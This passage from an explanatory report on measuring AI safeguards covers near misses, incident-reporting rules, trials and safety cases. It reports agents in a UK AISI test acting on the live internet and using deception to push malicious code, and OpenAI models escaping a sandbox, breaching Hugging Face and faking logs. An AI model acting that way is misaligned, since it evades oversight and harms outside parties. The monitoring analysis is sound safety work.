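AI has no widely adopted equivalent, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they have put the agreement into practice. Automated logs can't fully replace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

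### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio that became famous in workplace safety. For every accident that caused a major injury, he wrote, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top by the same proportion.

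Critics have never been able to check Heinrich's original records, and later studies found different ratios. Their more important objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes, so preventing falls and cut hands may not prevent a blowout. In 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury when a blowout caused an explosion that killed 11 people.

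The triangle is easier to defend within a single type of accident, which is closer to what Heinrich wrote. If agents often try to delete databases and barriers usually stop them, fewer attempts should mean fewer deletions. But the operator could not infer anything from those attempts about help with biological weapons. Even within one type, a fixed ratio does not account for how close each event came to harm. For the 45 near misses in the example, Heinrich's ratio would predict 45 / 300 = 0.15 major accidents, whether each event had one barrier left or five.

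Public records of AI agents contain far more harmful failures than harmless ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events. Of the 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 caused real harm and five did not. This is probably because few companies announce a failure that hurt nobody, rather than because agents cause harm nearly every time they fail.

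### Why reported counts can rise as safety improves

The number of reports depends on how many near misses happen and on what share of them people notice and report. Suppose an operator has 200 near misses in one year and staff report 20% of them, or 40. The operator then fixes some faults and makes reporting easier. The next year it has 100 near misses, and staff report 60% of them. Reports rise from 40 to 60 even though near misses have halved.

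Staff may report fewer near misses when a manager punishes someone for a mistake they reported, or sets a target for fewer near misses, since the easiest way to meet that target is to report less. An operator should compare voluntary reports with something that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report, such as automatic logs of how often the last barrier had to act. If reports fall and the logged events don't, people have probably stopped reporting.

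The source of the reports also affects how serious they look. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 179 of the 202 records of attacks in real use or failures without an attacker involved real harm (89%), compared with 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures of flaws (2%). If researchers published more in a given year, agents would look less harmful that year. The registry therefore can't show how often agents fail or whether they are becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports are too selective to be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

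### Why people take near misses as proof of safety

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. Participants, who included NASA staff and contractors, rated the manager of a space project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose project failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and made riskier choices than people who didn't.

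When a barrier holds, that is some evidence that it works, but a single success is weak evidence. If a barrier has failed 10 of 100 tests, another success lowers its estimated failure rate from 10% to 9.9%. In a near miss, an earlier barrier also failed, and people tend to overlook that failure when the outcome is good.

Something similar may happen with AI systems that usually work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest that repeated good experiences can increase people's reliance on these systems faster than the evidence justifies, while severe failures are too rare to correct the overreliance. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure the effect.

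Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how nearly the harm had happened, and less cautious when it emphasised that they had escaped. Managers who read "the reviewer stopped the deletion" may therefore feel reassured, whereas reading "the classifier failed and only the reviewer was left" may lead them to fix the classifier.

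### The UK institute's cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used deception to seek approval, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

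To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The barrier between the test environment and AISI's other systems held, since no agent tried to break through it.

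AISI had no control over the maintainer or over a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. A precursor analysis would need an estimate of how often maintainers approve malicious code of this kind. If they approved it one time in ten, each attempt would count as 0.1 expected harms, and if they approved it one time in 100, as 0.01. An operator in this position should list barriers outside its control separately, because it can't test or strengthen them.

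The incident also shows how several barriers can be missing for the same reason. AISI did not expect agents to use their internet access on real people, and had not thought it necessary to tell them to stay away from these methods. In both cases, it relied on agents keeping to their task. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

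The 19 unsanctioned actions are hard to interpret as a rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by one agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Overall, 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) included an unsanctioned action. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which led agents to believe wrongly that the tasks couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

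AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and will check that tasks can be solved as intended. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting thresholds

Earlier that month, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with their safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

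This was a harmful incident, since the agents had gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. It may also have been a near miss for something worse, but outsiders can't easily tell how near. A precursor analysis needs information about how well OpenAI's relevant safeguards had worked, and Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine this.

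California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
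- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can cover an event before anyone is harmed. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to deception in the text Sidhu and colleagues quote. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so someone could argue that the breach came close to the fourth kind, but they would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

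The EU's threshold is lower in some respects, because its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. But the EU definition still requires harm, so it probably wouldn't cover an event like AISI's, with no confirmed harm. New York has adopted California's definition and so has the same gap.

California may change its incident reporting rules. In November, a panel of experts appointed by the governor recommended that developers report more kinds of incident and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

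### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues that developers should report near misses. Its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the public learned of that year's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. If a developer doesn't disclose a near miss, other developers can't fix the same weakness, much as the operators at Three Mile Island didn't benefit from the warning at Davis-Besse.

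GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons, and regulators would check that developers had made the fixes. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

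The two cases support different parts of this proposal. Including near misses would cover events like those at AISI. The Hugging Face breach did cause harm, so California's rules would need a lower harm threshold or a broader definition of loss of control to cover it. A duty on developers might also miss some evaluations by outside testers, since the developer may not know what happened.

One objection is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If near misses included every classifier error that another barrier corrected, a large developer could have thousands, and the important ones would be hard to find.

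Precursor analysis can help limit the number of reports. In the earlier example, a rule that covered only near misses with one barrier left would require 5 reports instead of 45 and still cover 56% of the expected harm (0.5 of 0.9). If a weakness shared by the barriers in the other 40 events raised the expected harm from those events to 1.2, the same five reports would cover only 29% (0.5 of 1.7). Developers could report the closest events individually and summarise the rest every few months, including which barriers had failed. A developer that overestimated its barriers would still report too little, so the regulator would need to see the evidence for the barriers' estimated failure rates.

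Reporting also costs money, mainly for storing logs and investigating events. Developers should already be doing much of this to check whether their safeguards function, but independent investigations would add more work. Lawmakers could limit the burden by company size. SB 53, for example, requires a published safety framework only from companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the state's rules to go beyond reporting.

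Liability is a harder problem, because a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, allows officials to share them with the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Developers may respond by investigating less or avoiding written records, so a reporting duty could reduce how much anyone knows about incidents.

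GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. An earlier proposal from the policy institute IAPS, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The example of aviation supports the idea only in part, because its reporting system mainly protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, whereas an AI developer is a company that chose its safeguards.

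A safe harbour for near-miss reports gives up little at first, because there are no victims to compensate. But if the same weakness later causes harm, the report may be the best evidence that the developer knew about it, and the safe harbour could stop victims from using it. Lawmakers could protect the report itself but let victims sue if the developer then failed to fix the weakness. Developers would still have an incentive to act on a near miss, though some would be afraid to report a weakness they couldn't fix quickly.

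## How are effects outside the system measured?

Suppose a monitor misses 1,000 requests for fraudulent messages in a month. Its operator can estimate that number with an audit, but the number doesn't show whether anyone lost money. To measure the harm caused by the misses, the operator has to trace what people did with the messages and estimate how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

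### From an output to an outcome

Effects outside the system need a separate measure for each step that leads to them. An allowed output does harm only if someone uses it and it reaches a person or machine that it can damage. The effects of a false block can also spread, because the work it stops may matter to people who have never used the AI system.

| Step | After a harmful miss | After a false block |
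|---|---|---|
| Decision | Number of harmful outputs allowed | Number of legitimate tasks stopped |
| Use | Share of those outputs that someone puts to use | Share of those tasks that the user abandons, delays or finishes elsewhere |
| Exposure | People or machines that each output reaches | People or machines that depend on each task |
| Outcome | Losses, injuries or breaches among those exposed | Losses, illness or breaches because the work came late or never |

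In the fraud example, suppose that criminals send 200 of the 1,000 messages, that each message goes to 500 people, and that one recipient in 1,000 loses money. The misses then lead to 100 victims. If criminals sent 400 of the messages, there would be 200 victims with the same monitor miss rate.

The operator's logs usually cover only the first step. For the later steps, the operator needs outside information, such as banks' fraud reports, security companies' records of attacks or interviews with customers. It can rarely link a particular loss to a particular output, so it usually has to compare totals between groups of users or between periods.

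### Impact and displacement

Some of the 100 victims would have lost money even if the monitor had stopped every request, because criminals can write messages themselves or use another model. If 70 would have lost money anyway, the misses caused 30 losses. Impact is this difference between what happened and what would have happened without the misses. The capability gain score for jailbreaks makes the same kind of comparison, but to forecast what a technique could add rather than to measure actual outcomes.

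When a block sends people to another model or tool, the harm may move with them. This is called displacement. If *s* is the share of blocked people who switch, and *r* is the harm they do with the alternative as a share of what they would have done with the original, then

share of harm prevented = 1 − *sr*.

If 70% of blocked criminals switch to a tool that works just as well, blocking prevents 30% of the harm. If the other tool works only half as well, blocking prevents 65%.

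Displacement also reduces the harm from false blocks. If a blocked biologist gets an equally good answer from another model, the block may only delay the work by five minutes. An operator that weighs misses against false blocks therefore has to account for both researchers and attackers switching models. Assuming that only the researchers switch would be inconsistent.

The amount of displacement depends on what other developers do. If three models are equally useful to criminals and only one has a safeguard, nearly everyone it blocks can switch, and its developer will measure almost no effect. If all three have the safeguard, far fewer people can switch. A small effect for one developer acting alone is therefore weak evidence against an industry-wide safeguard.

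The measured impact of a safeguard also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Anthropic's broad biology block at the launch of Fable 5 was a large loss for biologists compared with an unguarded release, but a much smaller loss for users compared with delaying the model until a more precise classifier was ready. An impact figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluation states what would have replaced the safeguard.

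### How many people see the harmful material?

Online platforms publish measures of exposure that an AI developer could adapt. YouTube's Violative View Rate is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube takes a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers. Sampling views instead of videos weights each video by how often it was watched. Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) reports a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020.

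A system with a higher catch rate can still expose people to more harmful content. Suppose two video platforms each receive 100 videos that break the rules, and any video they fail to remove gets 20,000 views. Platform X removes 95 of the videos, each after 10,000 views. Platform Y removes 80, each after 100 views. In total, the harmful videos get 1,050,000 views on Platform X and 408,000 on Platform Y.

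Exposure measures change when the rules change or when reviewers apply them differently. YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in 2025, which slightly raised its Violative View Rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes a Meta report showing that the measured prevalence of nudity and graphic content rose on Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. An operator that changes its rules should therefore have reviewers relabel an old sample under the new rules before comparing the two periods.

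The platform also decides what breaks the rules. When YouTube launched its measure, the NZ Herald pointed out that the rate could fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations, and that no independent auditor checked the data.

The number of people who read an AI system's output can be a poor measure of how many people it could harm. A chatbot's private answer usually has one reader, but if that reader uses it to attack a hospital, thousands of patients may be at risk. An answer built into popular software can also affect many people who never see it. The developer should count the people the output could harm, and report severe and minor harms separately.

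### Randomised trials

The most direct way to estimate a safeguard's impact is to assign users at random to have it or not, and compare the two groups' outcomes. If the groups are large, they will be similar at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the safeguard.

A randomised trial of a safeguard works only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. A criminal who gets a refusal may open a second account and be assigned to the group without the safeguard. Randomising by request would make this worse, because people who are refused often ask again. It is better to randomise by user or organisation, and to keep following people who leave. If the trial loses track of them, the group with the safeguard could look safer only because its attackers moved to another model.

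Measuring rare harms also requires very large trials. If one user in 10,000 causes serious harm and a safeguard halves that rate, a trial needs about 470,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The bigger obstacle is often ethical. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) argue in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that randomly exempting users from moderation is difficult to defend, because the platform would leave up material that may hurt other people and malicious users could exploit the exemption to post more of it. The users' consent would not solve the problem, because the victims may be people outside the trial.

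Withholding a safeguard is unethical when the operator has good reason to believe it prevents severe or irreversible harm, especially to people who have not agreed to the risk. It would be wrong, for example, to switch off a classifier for biological weapons for a random half of users to see whether more attacks follow. A trial is easier to justify when it is unclear which option is better, the possible harm is minor and reversible, and the operator will stop early if one group does worse. An operator could, for instance, compare refusals with fallbacks for requests in its safety margin, or keep its existing safeguards for everyone and randomise only an unproven addition.

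### The biology trial

Researchers can also study a dangerous activity by giving volunteers a safer task that resembles it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The volunteers spent eight weeks in a supervised laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.

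In the group with access to the models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

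Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

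These figures apply to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the figures as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them will improve. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, as a real attacker would.

The trial measures the effect of access to a model, because neither group had a safeguard. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the comparison group had no models at all. To measure a safeguard, researchers would need a third group that used the same models with classifiers switched on. Write *I* for the success rate with the internet alone, *G* for the rate with a guarded model and *U* for the rate with an unguarded one. Then

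effect of access = *U* − *I*

harm prevented by the safeguard = *U* − *G*.

If people do at least as well with a guarded model as with no model, the safeguard can't prevent more than access to a model adds. The trial therefore gives a rough ceiling on what a safeguard could have prevented among these volunteers. The estimated ceiling is slightly below zero, but the top of the confidence interval would put it at about 11 percentage points if the internet group's rate of 6.6% is right.

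A trial of the safeguard itself would have to be much larger. If the classifiers cut the success rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to decide whether people could switch to other models. Hong and colleagues blocked models from other companies, so a third group under the same rules would have shown the safeguard's effect when people can't switch.

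### Staggered rollouts

An operator that plans to give all its customers a safeguard can introduce it to some of them first and use the others as a comparison until they receive it too. Suppose it gives half of its customers a new fraud classifier in March and the rest in June. Between February and April, monthly fraud reports per 100,000 users fall from 40 to 28 in the first group and from 42 to 37 in the second. The first group's rate fell by 12 and the second's by 5, so the estimated effect is 7 fewer monthly reports per 100,000 users.

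This assumes that reports would have fallen equally in both groups without the classifier. That might be false if the operator gave the classifier first to the customers with the most fraud, since an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one. Choosing the order of customers at random makes the assumption much safer.

Displacement between the groups can still make the safeguard look better than it is. Suppose reports would have fallen by 8 in both groups without the classifier, to 32 and 34. The classifier reduced reports by a further 4 in the first group, but criminals moved to unprotected customers, which added 3 reports in the second. The comparison gives an effect of 7, although with groups of equal size, three quarters of the fraud prevented in the first group moved to the second.

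A staggered rollout also withholds a safeguard, but only temporarily. It is easiest to defend when the operator couldn't have covered everyone at once. If the first group's results show that the safeguard prevents serious harm, the operator should speed up the rollout, even though doing so weakens the comparison.

### Before-and-after series

When a developer changes a safeguard for everyone at once, there is no comparison group. The developer can still compare outcomes before and after the change, but must assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the change and that nothing else important changed at the same time.

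One figure from before a safeguard and one from after aren't enough to judge its effect. Suppose an operator records 10, 12, 11 and 9 serious incidents in four successive months, and then 25 in the fifth. It introduces a safeguard, and the next month there are 12. Incidents have fallen by more than half since the fifth month, but they are slightly above the earlier average of 10.5. Operators often introduce safeguards after a bad month, so it is easy to mistake a return to the usual level for an effect of the safeguard.

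The August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards could be the basis for such a series, for example on how many biology students complete their work with the model. The series would show only the combined effect of the new policy and the retrained classifier.

A change can also attract enough attention to alter which prompts people try. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and violent messages shortly after its developer, xAI, had relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The timing suggests that the looser filters contributed, but screenshots spread within hours, and some users may have copied the prompts to see how Grok would respond. To estimate the filters' effect, xAI would need to compare the rate of such messages on similar prompts before and after the update.

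### Cases just above and just below a threshold

A classifier's threshold can sometimes substitute for random assignment. Requests that score just above it are much like those that score just below, but the system blocks only those above. If the people who sent the two groups of requests later behave differently, the block is a likely cause.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on Facebook in 2022. Facebook's classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold unless the reader changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. The researchers, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, drew on 412 million comments that American adults posted that summer.

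The thresholds did not separate the comments perfectly. Facebook deleted some comments with lower scores after users reported them, and other systems spared some with higher scores. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

effect of deletion = change in the outcome at the threshold / change in the share deleted at the threshold.

Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it, and that users with comments just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than users with comments just below it. Crossing the threshold raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of deletion is 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 fewer violations per user.

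In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook later hid or deleted by 0.95. Threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments. The drop was almost as large (0.88) when the researchers left out the original author, which suggests that deletion kept other people from joining in. They found no clear effect in longer threads.

Authors with no recent violations also broke the rules less after a deletion. In the following week, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, about half the average of 0.23 for authors just below the threshold. They posted about a third less that week. Their activity largely recovered within four weeks, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behaviour.

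The study compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook was already hiding comments just below the deletion threshold. Deletion may therefore have had a larger effect than the researchers could measure. But they counted only comments that Facebook hid or deleted as violations, so a commenter who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them.

The method depends on people being unable to control which side of the threshold they land on. If attackers rephrase requests until they get through, they will cluster just below the threshold, and the people there will no longer be comparable to those just above it. An unusually large number of requests just below the threshold is a warning sign. The operator also has to check that nothing else changes at the same score, such as whether accounts are automatically suspended.

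The results apply only to borderline cases. If an AI system's operator considers a miss far worse than a false block, almost all requests at its threshold will be harmless. Comparing users on either side of the threshold would then give a good estimate of how a false block affects them, but very little information about harm prevented, most of which may come from blocking requests with much higher scores.

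### The later cost of false blocks

An operator could use the threshold method to test whether false blocks delay security fixes. Suppose 500 engineers whose requests scored just above the threshold each fix one flaw, on average four days later than engineers whose requests scored just below it. If each flaw affects 20 machines, the blocks add 40,000 days on which a machine is open to attack. If attackers break into one machine for every 20,000 such days, the delay leads to two breaches. The operator can then count these breaches as harm from false blocks instead of guessing their number.

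There is much less public evidence about Fable 5. Security researchers' complaints about its classifiers don't show how long any fix was delayed or whether anyone exploited the flaw in the meantime.

There is just as little evidence on health questions. Anthropic's figure for the fallbacks that the August update avoided doesn't show how many people had given up on a health question, put off seeing a doctor or received a good answer from the weaker model. A follow-up survey could measure this, although people who had left the service would be hard to reach.

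There is also anecdotal evidence that false blocks push people towards models with fewer safeguards. One developer switched to an openly available model after Claude's safeguards interrupted his security work, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. An operator can count the users who stop sending requests after a block, but its own logs don't show whether they changed models, finished the task by hand or abandoned it.

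A legitimate user who moves to an openly available model after a blocked request may lose little if the model is good enough. But if the model runs on the user's own computer, no developer can monitor the work, including any harmful mistakes an agent makes. Counting only the blocked request therefore understates the oversight lost when a user moves permanently.

### What incident databases can show

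Incident databases record harm that someone has already noticed. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Human editors review each submission, and the database overrepresents English-language news and prominent cases. An OECD monitor automatically collects news reports in several languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025.

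The 55% rise in recorded incidents could reflect more use of AI, or journalists reporting a larger share of incidents, rather than less safe systems. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. In a survey of companies by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% reported an AI incident in each of the two years. But among the companies that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

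Totals for past years can also grow as older incidents are added. In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed new entries for a Kansas police officer's misuse of a licence-plate reader, which a local station had reported in 2022, and a knife attack in Zürich in 2024. The suspect in the Zürich case reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Whether this was a harmful miss depends on what he asked and what the chatbot answered, and its impact depends on whether the attack would have happened anyway. The police case involved no chatbot or AI agent, so it provides no evidence about how well their oversight systems work.

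Company filings add very little to the media record. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents to 21 US-listed companies and searched the reports each company filed with the securities regulator over the next 12 months. The companies specifically disclosed only four incidents (1.3%). For another three, the company mentioned a legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. A later review reclassified one of those three as a specific disclosure, which would raise that count to five. For 278 incidents, the researchers found only general language about similar technology or harm.

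The few disclosures mostly concerned incidents with large financial or legal consequences, including reported impacts of $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Seven incidents had any specific or legal disclosure, and only two of those were among the 42 rated severe, which is too few to tell whether severity makes disclosure more likely. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 78% of the sample, which excludes private companies.

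The low rate doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can seriously hurt someone without affecting a large company's finances. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the types of risk that companies disclosed. Of 1,901 incidents, half belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. They reported fewer than 2% of the individual incidents.

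An operator can learn more from individual entries than from the annual totals. It can use each entry to start a search of its old logs, even if the incident involved another company's model. The database may also contain kinds of harm that the operator's monitor has no category for, and an audit based on the operator's existing rules would overlook them.

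## What should an assurance programme report, and how can its figures mislead?

An operator that used every method described so far would have dozens of figures, and at any given time a few of them would be improving. It should choose a small set in advance and publish the whole set every time.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Uncertainty to publish | Action after a bad value |
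|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, by severity band | Harmful items let through or stopped too late | All harmful items in the band | Audits and seeded tests | Upper limit, and number of cases behind it | Lower the threshold, or withdraw the feature if the band is severe |
| False blocks, by user group | Legitimate requests wrongly refused, rerouted or delayed | All legitimate requests from the group | Expert review of flags, and request counts | Range, and how often experts disagree | Retrain the classifier or give vetted users access |
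| Share of traffic monitored | Requests and agent actions the monitor checked | All requests and actions, including internal ones | Billing or server records | Traffic the records may omit | Close the unmonitored route |
| Time to intervention | Harmful flagged items stopped before the harm | All harmful flagged items | Timestamps for flags, decisions and effects | Range, and the slowest cases | Block automatically or add reviewers |
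| Near misses, by barriers remaining | Events with none, one or more left | Agent runs, in millions | Barrier logs and staff reports | Doubt about barriers' failure rates | Repair the failed barrier, and pause the activity if none was left |
| One outcome for each main harm | For fraud, people who lost money | People exposed | Banks, victims and security companies | Range, including doubt about what would have happened anyway | Search old logs and repeat the miss audit |

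The share of traffic monitored is easy to overlook, because a monitor's logs contain only what it checked. The count of all traffic has to come from another source, such as billing records. If Monitor A catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but a fifth of all harmful requests come through an internal tool that isn't connected to it, the system catches only 72% of all harmful requests.

Published benchmarks are little help with the first row. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

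### Early warnings and outcomes

Safety engineers call a measure "lagging" if it counts losses that have already happened and "leading" if it gives warning beforehand. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, uses both. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives road collisions as an example of a lagging measure and pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect as an example of a leading one.

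In the table, fraud losses are a lagging measure, while near misses, slow interventions and unmonitored traffic are leading ones. Misses can be either, because a fraudulent message that got through is a past failure of the monitor and also a sign of losses to come.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The panel that examined BP's safety management after the Texas City explosion similarly found that relying mainly on after-the-fact measures had impaired the company's ability to detect deteriorating conditions (quoted in Hopkins, 2009).

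Leading indicators are useful only if they predict outcomes, so the standard strongly recommends comparing the two. If an operator estimates 0.9 harms a year from its near misses and five occur, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The barriers probably fail more often than the operator assumed, or staff are overlooking near misses.

The standard's term for a measure that can do this is a safety performance indicator. It has to come from observation and have a threshold that, when crossed, shows a specific safety claim to be false. Ride smoothness matters to passengers, but it isn't a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. The number of requests an AI system blocked last month usually isn't one either, because no value would show a safety claim to be false.

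### Action limits and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a top claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for the smallest claims. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that, under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. Readers should therefore check the top claim before any figures.

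An action limit is a value, chosen in advance, at which the operator has to do something specific. Suppose a company lets agents work on its customers' databases, and its top claim is that it expects at most 0.5 permanent losses of data a year. Agents attempt about 200 destructive commands a year. Three smaller claims support the top one:

- The monitor stops at least 85% of destructive commands.
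- The agents' permissions stop at least 90% of the commands that get past the monitor.
- When both fail, a backup restores the data at least 90% of the time.

At these rates, the company would expect 200 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3 losses a year. Each month it runs 200 seeded tests of the monitor, and it must act if the monitor catches fewer than 160. A monitor with a true catch rate of 85% will fall below that limit in only about 2% of months. If the true rate drops to 75%, it will fall below the limit in more than 90% of months.

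After a model update, the monitor catches 140 of the 200 tests. The plausible range for its catch rate is about 63% to 76%, so the 85% claim is false. The evidence no longer supports the top claim either, because at a 70% catch rate the company would expect 0.6 losses a year.

The company decided in advance that agents would then need a person's approval for every destructive command, so the restriction takes effect the same day. Staff find that the new model unintentionally hides such commands inside longer scripts, which were rare in the classifier's training data. They retrain the classifier, test it on new seeds that include scripts, and add a separate claim about scripts to the safety case. They also retest the permissions and backups, since the update may have changed those rates too. The company lifts the restriction only when the new evidence supports the top claim.

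Changing the monitor's claim to "at least 65%" would be quicker, and a result of 70% appears to satisfy that claim. But a 65% catch rate would mean 0.7 expected losses a year, so the company would also have to weaken its top claim and explain why it now considers more data loss acceptable.

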